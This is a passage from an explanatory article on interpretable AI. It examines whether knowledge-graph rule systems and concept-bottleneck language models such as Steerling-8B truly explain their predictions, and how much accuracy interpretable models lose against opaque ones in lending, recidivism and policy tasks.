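Deleting a fact sometimes leaves a prediction unchanged because another rule leads to the same answer. In an example with invented confidences, Meilicke and colleagues give 0.8 to the rule that people speak the official language of the country they live in, and 0.95 to the narrower rule that residents of Germany speak German. Deleting the fact that German is Germany's official language would not change the prediction for someone living there, because the narrower rule doesn't use that fact.

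A rule's confidence can also be misleading. An example is the rule that if X and B have the same son, and B's spouse is Y, then X is married to Y. If X and B can be the same person, the rule mostly repeats that people are married to their spouses, so its confidence is far too high. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different things. On WN18, a graph of word meanings, this requirement cut the number of high-confidence rules from 2,004 to 215, and the share of queries with the right answer ranked first rose from 74% to 94%.

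Even when a rule's confidence is accurate, it describes a pattern in the graph, not a cause. In an example from *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023), AnyBURL learned the rule from medical data that drugs linked to tachycardia (a fast heartbeat) are also linked to hypotension (low blood pressure). The rule held in 150 of 238 cases, a confidence of 63%.

### Where a language model remains free

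AnyBURL answers queries in the graph's own format, such as "Ana, nationality, ?". To answer questions in ordinary English, developers add a language model, and how well the path explains the answer depends on which steps that model performs.

Some systems use the language model only to translate the question into a formal query, which a program then runs on the graph. The query and the stored facts determine the answer, as the rules do in AnyBURL. The translation is still opaque, so the query may faithfully explain how the answer was produced even when the model mistranslated the question.

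Other systems retrieve information from the graph and then have the language model write the answer. In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), the model first generates a chain of relations, such as "born in" followed by "city in". The system retrieves the matching paths from the graph and prompts the model again to answer the question based on them. These paths exist in the graph, but the model can still answer without using them.

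Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, restrict the model more tightly, but only for part of the process:

1. A program collects every path of up to two steps from the things named in the question.
2. A small language model writes a path one token at a time. The program blocks any token that would not continue one of the collected paths.
3. Once the path is complete, the program lifts the restriction, and the same model writes a candidate answer.
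4. A larger language model reads ten paths with their candidate answers and writes the final answer.

For a question q, path w and candidate answer a, the first model's probability is

P(a, w | q) = P(a | q, w) × ∏ P(wᵢ | q, w₁…wᵢ₋₁) · C(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁),

where wᵢ is the path's i-th token. C is 1 if the token continues a real path and 0 otherwise. It applies to every token of the path but does not appear in P(a | q, w), the step from path to answer.

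Luo and colleagues report that 100% of their system's correct answers came with "faithful" reasoning, meaning that the reasoning path exists in the graph. The constraint guarantees this result but not faithfulness in the sense of the earlier sections, because the system might have given the same answer with a different path.

In one of their examples, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the constraint, it wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer cannot have followed from the path. With the constraint, both the path and the answer gave Mobile, but the model still wrote the answer freely, and it could evidently produce the right one without a correct path. In another example, the question asked for a man's wife, and the constrained path led from him to his child and from the child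 to the other parent. The path was in the graph and the answer was right, but the path doesn't show that the two were married, since unmarried people can also have a child together.

Systems that only retrieve facts and add them to the prompt constrain the model least. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sorting answers by their source. The graph may have produced the whole answer, it may have supplied candidates from which the model chose, or the model may have answered from its own knowledge. One system can do all three on different questions, so a user would need this label for each answer. As with verbalizers, a correct answer doesn't show where its knowledge came from.

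### Deleting and replacing facts

Researchers can test whether a system relies on its graph by altering the graph and asking the same questions again. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with small neural networks that combined a text encoder with a graph of common-sense facts. They trained the networks on the original graph, froze them, and changed or deleted almost everything in the graph. The table gives one network's accuracy, in percent, on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

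| Graph | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text encoder only) | 62.0 | 53.4 |
| Original | 68.0 | 57.2 |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.6 | 51.0 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 67.7 | 55.5 |

On OpenBookQA, nearly all of the improvement from the graph remained after nearly all its facts were deleted, so the facts can't have produced it. On CommonsenseQA, deletion eliminated the improvement, but the program trained to find implausible relations that would keep accuracy high preserved about half of it. In a separate test on film recommendations, replacing the relations had little effect, but deleting the links made the results worse than having no graph. The networks' explanations were the paths they attended to most. Human raters gave the original graph's paths an average of about 0.1 out of 1 for relevance to the question.

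Current systems depend more on the facts they receive, at least for questions whose answers are in the graph. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant facts. They removed up to 30% of these facts and measured the change in F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both wrong and missing answers. Removing the facts closest to the answer lowered every system's score by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing facts around the things named in the question often had little effect, and some systems improved.

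These losses show that the systems used the facts near the answer, but not that those facts determined every answer. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that received the facts in its prompt, still answered most questions correctly, although its score fell from 90 points to 73. It may have used the remaining facts or its own knowledge. The remaining facts probably helped, because four such language models lost an average of 27 points on questions with small graphs but only 7 on questions with large ones.

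Testing the same model without a graph helps to separate the two sources. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested systems on two sets of questions, WebQSP and the harder CWQ, whose answers are in the public graph Freebase. They ran the tests with the full graph and after deleting 40% of the facts on the paths to the correct answers. ChatKBQA translates questions into formal queries. Its figures come from an earlier study that used the same deletions. In Think-on-Graph, a language model explores the graph step by step and then answers. Explore-over-Graph does the same but also tries to fill in missing facts. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

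| System | WebQSP, full | WebQSP, 40% deleted | CWQ, full | CWQ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA | 78.1 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.5 without a graph | 79.1 | 79.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5, Think-on-Graph | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.5, Explore-over-Graph | 87.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without a graph | 80.7 | 80.7 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Think-on-Graph | 85.8 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
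| Claude Opus 4.8, Explore-over-Graph | 89.2 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

ChatKBQA lost more than a third of its correct answers on WebQSP and almost half on CWQ, as expected when the answer has to come from the graph. GPT-5.5 with Think-on-Graph lost far less and scored almost exactly as it would have without a graph. This robustness, which developers usually welcome, also suggests that many of the answers never depended on the path, though the scores don't show which ones.

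Replacing a fact can reveal more than deleting it. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark that replaces the correct answer in the graph with a plausible wrong one. If someone changed the graph to place Porto in Spain, the birthplace rule would predict that Ana is Spanish. A language model that still answered "Portuguese" would not have used the stored fact.

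Ignoring the graph is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that a language model's own knowledge helps most with geography, such as borders and capitals, which models usually get right and graphs often lack. For facts that change over time, the graph may be current when the model is out of date, yet the combined system sometimes uses the model's version.

A user could also alter the graph to explain a single answer. *XGRAG* (2026) does this for systems that retrieve graph facts, but it first had to replace the standard prompt, which invited the model to add outside knowledge, with one that restricted it to the supplied facts. Its explanations therefore apply to the model under the stricter prompt, and the model might rely on other information under the usual one.

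### Accuracy on missing links

Researchers compare rules with opaque methods on link prediction, in which a program has to complete facts that the researchers have held back. The main opaque methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that training assigns to each entity and relation. One of these methods, TransE, adds the numbers for "Ana" to those for "nationality" and looks for the country whose numbers are closest to the result. A rule lists the facts it used, but no path explains why training produced these numbers. *From Explanations to Interventions* (2026) mentions work by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who had to search for single facts whose addition or deletion would change a link prediction.

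*Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) compares 12 methods under one protocol. It reports the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. If a program ranks the correct answers to three queries 1st, 2nd and 10th, it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.53. The table shows results for five of the methods on graphs drawn from WordNet (WN18RR), Freebase (FB15k-237) and Wikidata (CoDEx-S).

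| Method | Type | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | rules | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| AnyBURL | rules | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| TransE | embeddings | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ComplEx | embeddings | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| NBFNet | neural network over paths | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

AnyBURL came close to ComplEx on the graph of word meanings but was well behind on the other two. NBFNet, the best method on two of the graphs, also uses paths, but it combines them with a neural network, so no single path determines the answer.

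The protocol probably overstates the accuracy lost by using rules. Méroué and colleagues ran the rule-based methods with default settings but used settings tuned by earlier researchers for most of the embedding methods. They also gave tied candidates the worst rank in the tie, which may lower the results of rule-based methods more because a rule gives the same score to every candidate it reaches. In 2020, Meilicke and colleagues found that AnyBURL ranked first or second on 12 of 15 measures against the leading methods of the time. A newer rule-based method, *SLogic* (2025), scores 0.30 on FB15k-237. Its developers attribute the remaining difficulty to the density of that graph, where one rule can lead to many possible answers.

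Rules also work for entities added to the graph after training, an advantage that these benchmarks don't measure. A rule about birthplaces, for example, works for a newly added person. *GLIDR* (2025) cautions that the comparison with embedding methods is unfair because those methods can store information about each entity during training, and that they do much worse when the test entities are all new.

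Rules also give more consistent answers. Méroué and colleagues trained each method 20 times with different random starting points. On CoDEx-S, the embedding method ConvE scored 0.45 in a typical run, but choosing the best of its 20 answers to each query would have given 0.64. So equally accurate runs got different queries right. AnyBURL's score would have risen only from 0.30 to 0.31, although it varied more on FB15k-237. Opaque methods also miss many answers. For about a third of the queries, none of the 12 methods ranked the right answer first in any run.

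### Accuracy on questions in English

Answering by formal query loses surprisingly little accuracy when the graph is complete. On CWQ, ChatKBQA scored 76.5, against 78.0 for GPT-5.5 with Think-on-Graph and 80.5 with Explore-over-Graph, even though ChatKBQA dates from 2024. The gap was larger on WebQSP, at 8 to 9 points. However, these benchmarks favour the graph because Freebase contains the answers. The 40% deletions may be closer to what a lender or hospital would face with its own data.

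Restricting a language model to real paths doesn't seem to reduce accuracy either. When Luo and colleagues removed their constraint, accuracy fell on WebQSP and stayed almost the same on CWQ, where the share of correct answers with a real path dropped to 48.1%. But their system relies heavily on a larger, unconstrained model to write the final answer. Without it, F1 fell from 73.2 to 57.0 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 39.4 on CWQ. The smaller model still found most of the right answers but included many wrong ones, so the full system's accuracy isn't evidence that paths alone could do as well.

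### What a graph leaves out

To repair a graph with missing facts, Explore-over-Graph uses ComplEx to suggest likely entities, and a language model selects from them. This restores much of the lost accuracy, but a path may then include a fact that was never in the graph, and the reason for including it lies in a list of learned numbers.

False facts in the graph are also a problem, even though a path through one still correctly explains how the program reached its answer. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) reports that a medical fact-checking system performed worse after its developers added 20% false links to its graph or deleted 20% of the entities.

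A graph's vocabulary also limits which reasons a path can include. *OMNIA* (2026) notes that under a common assumption, programs that complete a graph can only recombine the entities and relations already in it. If a lender's graph has relations for employers and addresses but none for caring for a sick relative, no path can include that reason.

AnyBURL's rules are chains of conditions that must all hold, with no way to express "unless", so they can't directly exclude the children of foreign diplomats from the birthplace rule. Longer rules could capture more, but the study of medical graphs found that adding one step required too much time and memory to be practical. Even with short rules, making the predictions took up to 12 hours on 76 processors.

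A graph represents matters of degree poorly because a fact is either in it or not. Harrow Freight, the employer in an earlier example, was "close to bankruptcy". A graph with a relation for insolvency can't represent a firm that is only close to it. The lender could add a relation for financial difficulty, but someone would have to decide where difficulty begins, and a firm just short of that point would look the same as a healthy one. Rule confidence doesn't solve this because it measures the share of cases in which a rule held, not how much trouble a firm is in. AnyBURL also doesn't add up weak evidence. If five rules each predict with a confidence of 0.3 that an applicant will default, the score is still 0.3, whereas an additive model could count all five signs towards a refusal.

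## Neural networks with a readable layer built in

Neural networks can represent matters of degree, such as how close a firm is to bankruptcy, and can add up several weak signs of risk. A concept bottleneck is a layer that lets a network do this with named concepts. The network first estimates how strongly each concept applies to the input, then computes its prediction from those estimates. In a strict bottleneck, the prediction can depend only on these concepts, whereas the network hardly used the facts that RECAP kept readable.

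Koh and colleagues formalized the design in 2020:

input → concept values → prediction

An ordinary neural network computes the concept values, and the last step can be as simple as a weighted sum of those values. Each training example needs both the correct prediction and the correct value of each concept. A lender, for example, would need past applications that somebody had marked for "high debt", "short stay" and so on.

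Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with concepts such as bone spurs, and on bird photographs, with concepts such as wing color. Their models were competitive with ordinary networks in accuracy. A doctor can also interpret a bone spur more easily than the single pixels a decision tree would test.

A strict bottleneck loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, because information that no concept covers can't reach the prediction. Gao and colleagues describe this as a common problem. If a lender's list had no concept for seasonal work, for example, the network couldn't treat a ski instructor differently from an office worker with the same concept values. Hybrid designs add a second channel for information that the named concepts don't cover. Language models need such a channel, since nobody can list in advance everything that might affect the next word.

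### An exact sum

If the last step is a weighted sum, the score of each possible output is the sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder from the second channel. Suppose a lender's language model reads an application and gives the word "refuse" a score of 4.0. "High debt" contributes 2.1, "short stay" 0.7 and "stable employer" −0.4, and the remainder is 1.6:

2.1 + 0.7 − 0.4 + 1.6 = 4.0

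Each concept's contribution to output y is

φ_c(y) = k_c × (K_c · W_y),

where k_c is the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1. K_c is the direction that the concept adds to the hidden state, and W_y is the list of weights that turns the hidden state into a score for y. The product in brackets is fixed after training. If it is 3 for "high debt" and "refuse", an activation of 0.7 contributes 2.1.

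Removing "high debt" and holding the rest fixed lowers the score by exactly 2.1, to 1.9. This meets the agreement condition, one of the five for inherent interpretability, with no error. The removal also changes the score for "approve", and the lender can calculate that change in the same way to see which word would then score higher.

But the lender can use the sum to predict the effect of changing the layer, not of changing the application. If the applicant paid off some debt, the network would compute a new hidden state, and all four numbers could change. With a decision tree, the lender could predict the new outcome from the thresholds. The sum also doesn't show why "high debt" was active. The network may have based it on the debt figure or inferred it from the short stay or the applicant's postcode.

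### Leakage

The earlier example of a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes gender is a case of leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021. Leakage can arise because an activation can take many values between 0 and 1, and training reinforces any use of those values that improves the prediction.

Suppose two applicants both have debt at 45% of income. The network has learned to set "high debt" to 0.7 for the one who has lived at the same address for a long time and to 0.9 for the one who has just moved. With the same multiplier of 3, "high debt" adds 2.1 to the first applicant's "refuse" score and 2.7 to the second's. Removing the concept would lower the second applicant's score by exactly 2.7. But 0.6 of that came from the address, and the lender would wrongly tell the applicant that it was all due to debt.

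Koh and colleagues could prevent this by training the two parts separately. The last step learned from the correct concept values instead of the network's estimates, so errors in the prediction never altered the estimates. Madsen and colleagues object that a language model trained this way would be unprepared for ordinary use, when it has only its own estimates. They compromise by supplying the correct values at the start of training and then less and less often.

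In their small test models, the schedule made a large difference. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the words that each concept promotes match its label. The average was about 3.7 when they kept supplying the correct values half the time, but about 2.6 when they phased them out completely. They used the first schedule for the main training of their full-size model, then phased out the correct values in a shorter second stage. The full-size model kept a rating of about 3.8, but from then on nothing prevented the training for better predictions from altering the concept estimates.

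### Steerling-8B

The largest test of this approach is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters (learned weights) that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described its training in a paper that August. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in a block of 64 hidden tokens in any order instead of always writing from left to right.

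Its concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the step that scores each token. The module splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the combined contribution of 33,732 named concepts, û is that of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the network develops during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the scoring step is linear, every token's score splits into the same three parts. At each position, the module uses only the 32 most relevant named concepts and the 128 most relevant unnamed ones, so an explanation has at most 160 entries plus the remainder.

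The module calculates the remainder, ε, by subtracting k̂ and û from h, so the three parts add up to the original hidden state. In ordinary use, the scoring step therefore receives exactly what it would receive without the module. When someone removes a concept, the remainder has to stay fixed, because recalculating it would add back what was removed. In the loan example, recalculating it after removing "high debt" would raise it from 1.6 to 3.7, and the score would still be 4.0.

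Training pushes the network towards using concepts by randomly omitting the remainder (10% of the time at first, later 30%) and teaching the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the named ones miss. Because the model still has a remainder, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* goes too far when it describes the module as forcing every prediction through human-interpretable concepts.

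Madsen and colleagues also tried a strict version with no remainder, using models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage from four options, fell from about 36% to 31%. It fell even though the strict version had over 100,000 unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones missed.

### Labeling a trillion tokens

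Nobody could label enough text by hand to train such a model, so Madsen and colleagues automated the work:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and tagged each with phrases describing its topic, purpose and style. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
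3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to new passages. It then labeled about 11 billion of them, or some 1.5 trillion tokens.

Most of the concepts are topics, and 38% of them fall under science in the US Library of Congress's classification. A topic often doesn't explain why the model made a decision. For example, while processing a loan application, the model might activate "consumer credit" whether it was going to approve or refuse the loan.

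The labels are also approximate. Another language model rated the smaller model's labels for relevance, and they averaged 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Each label covers a whole passage, without marking which words express the concept. Training therefore uses the probability that the concept appears at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…,

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the tokens the model has to fill in. With two such tokens and activations of 0.5 and 0.2, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The network can learn to activate the concept at any of these tokens.

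Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. Without seeing the label, nine annotators read lists of words unusually common in passages with that label. They found a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses and called the list incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts.

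This is good evidence that the names suit the labeled passages. It doesn't show that the variable called "sports" inside Steerling-8B encodes only sports. The rating of the words that each concept promotes tests this more directly, but gender could still influence when "sports" becomes active without affecting which words it promotes.

Steerling-8B's error in detecting concepts is 0.002, which is less impressive than it sounds. The figure is an average over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. In a test on new passages, the labeling model assigned about eight concepts to each. A network that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have an average error of

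(8 × 8.35 + 8)/33,732 ≈ 0.002,

where 8.35 is the penalty for each concept that is present and the other 8 is the total penalty for all those that are absent. Steerling-8B may do considerably better than this, but the rounded figure can't show it.

### How much depends on named concepts

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues use

share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|),

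where each term is the size of that part's total contribution to a token's score. In the loan example, the three named concepts total 2.4, so the share is 2.4/(2.4 + 1.6) = 60%. It would also be 60% if the 2.4 had come entirely from unnamed concepts, but then the lender would have no reason to give the applicant.

For Steerling-8B, the average share was 88%, rising to 89% after further training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B*, gives a figure of over 84%. These figures all combine named and unnamed concepts, so named concepts might account for most of the 88% or very little of it. Someone could study and name the unnamed concepts later, but that would be post hoc explanation. The instruction training also nearly doubled the measured overlap between the named and unnamed parts, which makes it harder to tell what each contributes.

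A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that rewarding a network for activating labeled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. The additive form partly answers this, because each concept changes the final score by the stated amount. But the earlier layers could compute a refusal from the postcode and then activate "high debt" because it usually accompanies refusals. The remainder and the other concepts might produce the same refusal without "high debt".

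Steering tests show that a concept readable in a model's hidden states can't always be used to control its output. After the model's main training, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the hidden states in several layers. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the addition, because the model's training had not included such changes. After some further training with these changes, the model expressed the chosen concepts more strongly, with an average score of 1.25 out of 2, up from 1.07, and its writing quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking for the concept in the prompt, before this further training, had produced weaker expression of the concept (0.91) but much better writing (1.59).

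### What the concept module costs

The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4% in Steerling-8B. With the same list of concepts, it would make up under 1% in the largest models, because the rest of the network grows much faster than the module.

To measure how the module affects capability, Madsen and colleagues trained conventional and diffusion language models of many sizes, with and without it, on the same data. For each amount of computation, they estimated the lowest prediction loss that each kind of model could reach. They report that the interpretable models improved at the same rate as the opaque ones, with a small constant gap between them.

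In the fitted curves, ten times the computation reduced the loss by about 13% for conventional models without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. Madsen and colleagues attribute the faster improvement with the module to the smallest models, which it hinders most. The results are good evidence that the module's harm to performance didn't grow over the range tested, but they don't establish that it was constant.

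That range was also fairly narrow. The paper says the experiments cover three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists for these comparisons span a factor of 17 without the module and 31 with it. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. Its loss was 2.72, close to the 2.61 predicted from the smaller interpretable models. This shows that the approach scales predictably, but not how well an opaque version of the same size would have done.

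Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models from 2025 or earlier, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average percentage scores on seven tests before instruction training and six afterwards.

| Model | Before instruction training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
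| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scored about 6 points below the other models' average of 57.8 before instruction training, or roughly 10% lower. After instruction training, it scored 12 points below the other models' average of 45.4, or 26% lower.

Neither gap measures how much accuracy is lost to interpretability, because the models also differ in computation, data and training methods. Data and training methods had large effects on Steerling-8B itself. Its first training data contained little mathematics, and late in training the developers hid too many of the words it was learning from. After they corrected both problems, with the concept module in place throughout, its score rose from 14% to 44% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 30%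 to 46% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Such differences could account for the entire 6-point gap, or they could be hiding a larger loss from interpretability.

The paired experiments isolate the module's effect much better, but they compare prediction loss rather than task performance. The most informative test would be to train a second 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module.

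All of these results also come from a company evaluating its own product with measures it largely designed. The paper reports several failures, including the decline on MMLU and the concepts that wouldn't activate. Outside researchers can run the released model and check many of the measurements. But Guide Labs released it without the training code, which makes the paired experiments hard to repeat.

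### Smaller vocabularies and sparser connections

Concept bottlenecks are easier to build for narrower tasks. Sun and colleagues (2025) built concept-bottleneck language models with a second, unnamed channel. They trained an opposing classifier to detect the named concepts in that channel, and trained the model to remove whatever the classifier found. Madsen and colleagues note that the concepts were specific to each dataset. For news articles, they were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Sun and colleagues found that their models were competitive with ordinary ones at text classification, and sometimes better. Because these tasks have so few possible answers, a short list of concepts can cover most of what they require, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy a general-purpose model would lose.

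Other designs don't use labels. Gao and colleagues describe Backpack language models, which give each word several fixed lists of numbers intended to represent its different senses. The model scores the next word from a weighted sum of these lists, much as Steerling-8B does with concepts. Codebook features replace each hidden state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list. In both designs, people have to work out what the senses or entries mean. The tests of codebook features used fairly small models and few tasks.

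OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers make the connections readable instead of adding a readable layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of a network's weights to be zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. For a simple task, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string in code, they deleted every part the task didn't need. They could then trace the steps from input to output through the remaining parts, which a concept bottleneck doesn't allow.

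The loss of capability was clearer here than for Steerling-8B. At a given size, sparser weights made the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas Steerling-8B has billions.

### Where each network is still opaque

| Design | Readable part | Opaque part |
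|---|---|---|
| Strict concept bottleneck | how the concepts produce the prediction | how the network computes the concepts |
| Steerling-8B | the named concepts' contributions to each score | the 32 transformer layers, the unnamed concepts and the remainder |
| Concept-bottleneck language models | the named concepts' contributions | the language model beneath them and the unnamed channel |
| Backpack language models | the word senses and how they add up | how the network chooses their weights |
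| Weight-sparse transformers | the circuits for tasks that researchers have traced | everything else the network does |

All of these designs except the sparse transformers put the readable part at the end of a large ordinary network. The simple arithmetic of the last step does not show what happens before it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered an ordinary language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added to the hidden states. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered the model towards one task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one.

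A lender using Steerling-8B could therefore tell an applicant exactly how much "high debt" added to the score for "refuse". To find out what activated "high debt", the lender would have to change the application and rerun the model, or use a post hoc method on the layers below.

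## How much accuracy interpretable models lose

No developer has trained an opaque version of Steerling-8B on the same data, so nobody knows exactly how much the model's readable layer reduces its accuracy. Small models are easier to compare. A lender can train a decision tree and a neural network on the same past loans, then count each model's mistakes on loans that weren't used in training. In published comparisons of this kind, the interpretable model makes anywhere from the same number of errors to several times as many.

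### Making a fair comparison

A fair comparison requires the same training data, test cases and tuning effort for both models. Most methods have settings that developers choose by trial and error, so a researcher who tries 200 settings for a neural network and one for a tree will exaggerate the gap in accuracy. In *TabArena*, a benchmark for predictions from tables of data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried each tunable method with its default settings and 200 random alternatives. The interpretable model also needs a size limit, because a tree with 5,000 leaves may be as accurate as a network but is too large for anyone to understand.

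Researchers usually report the accuracy gap between models in percentage points, which can hide how much worse one model is. A two-point drop from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors, while a drop from 67% to 65% increases it by only 6%.

A share of "predictive power" can mislead too. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose 20% of borrowers default, so a lender who expects everyone to repay is wrong 20% of the time. If a complex model cuts this error rate to 10% and a simple one cuts it to 11%, the simple model achieves 90% of the improvement but makes 10% more mistakes than the complex one.

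### Recidivism, credit and drug discovery

Rudin's best-known example of an interpretable model that loses nothing is a short list of rules for predicting who will be arrested again. A program called CORELS learned the list from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offenses, or
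- of any age with more than three previous offenses.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as the courts' tool COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on data from the same county, compared with about 67% for a weighted sum of only age and number of previous convictions.

Matching COMPAS is weak evidence that interpretable models lose little accuracy, because COMPAS is wrong about one person in three and may simply be a poor opaque model. A fairer test is to train both kinds of model on the same records. Laub and colleagues cite a 2023 study that did this for recidivism and found that interpretable models could perform just as well. Rudin co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for her view, but the objection about COMPAS doesn't apply to it.

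Rudin's credit-scoring example comes from a 2018 contest in which FICO released data on applications for home-equity loans and asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. Her team submitted an interpretable model instead, which grouped the applicant's features into a few small scores and combined those into an overall risk. The team reported about the same accuracy as the best opaque models. Lenders often consider fewer kinds of model. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off between logistic regression and large collections of trees, which leaves out the additive models in between.

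Garouani and colleagues cite a study by Johansson and colleagues that compared opaque and transparent methods on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks. The opaque methods were generally more accurate, but the difference was often quite small.

### Students at risk and undervalued houses

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured both accuracy and understanding on two public policy problems. In one, a school system has to find the students most likely to fail and can offer tutoring to 25% of its students. In the other, a county has to find houses worth at least $645,000 and can send inspectors to 25% of all houses. The table gives each model's error rate over all cases and its precision, the share of correct picks among the 25% of cases it ranked highest.

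| Model | Students: errors | Students: precision | Houses: errors | Houses: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 11% | 77% | 11% | 85% |
| Random forest (many trees) | 13% | 70% | 11% | 78% |
| Logistic regression | 12% | 77% | 12% | 75% |
| Single decision tree | 18% | 58% | 14% | 78% |
| Baseline | 23% | 20% | 25% | 20% |

Logistic regression, one of the two interpretable models, made only one more error per 100 cases than XGBoost on each problem. The other, a single tree, made 64% more errors than XGBoost on the student problem and improved on the baseline by less than half as much.

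The size of the loss also depends on the measure. On the housing data, the error rates of XGBoost and logistic regression differ by one percentage point, but their precision differs by ten. Out of 100 inspections, the county would waste 15 with XGBoost, 22 with the tree and 25 with logistic regression. Precision matters most if inspectors are scarce. The student results are less reliable because two features included information from the year the models had to predict. Bell and colleagues kept these features because they made the task easier for every model.

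To measure understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Every participant saw an overview of a model, including the importance of each feature. Some also saw the tree's diagram, the regression's formula or a chart of SHAP scores for a random forest, while others saw only the overview of the forest. Participants then predicted the model's output for a new student or house and, in a separate task, named the model's most important feature.

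On average, people did no better with the interpretable models and found them more confusing. In the education study, the group that predicted best had the random forest and no extra explanation. People who used the decision tree often named the feature at the top of the diagram as the most important, whether or not it was.

The result is a reason not to assume that a tree diagram helps its readers, but it doesn't show that people understood how the forest worked. A teacher can guess that a student who has failed before will be rated a risk, and the group without a diagram, formula or chart shows how well such guesses do. The diagram also has uses that the tasks didn't test, such as checking a single decision by hand. XGBoost, not the forest, had the best accuracy scores in the study.

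### Additive models against the strongest opaque ones

Bell and colleagues did not test additive models, which usually beat both single trees and logistic regression. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all 14 methods, in 68,500 runs, and found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. Laub and colleagues report that their additive neural network predicted insurance claims better than other methods, including opaque ones, in most of their comparisons.

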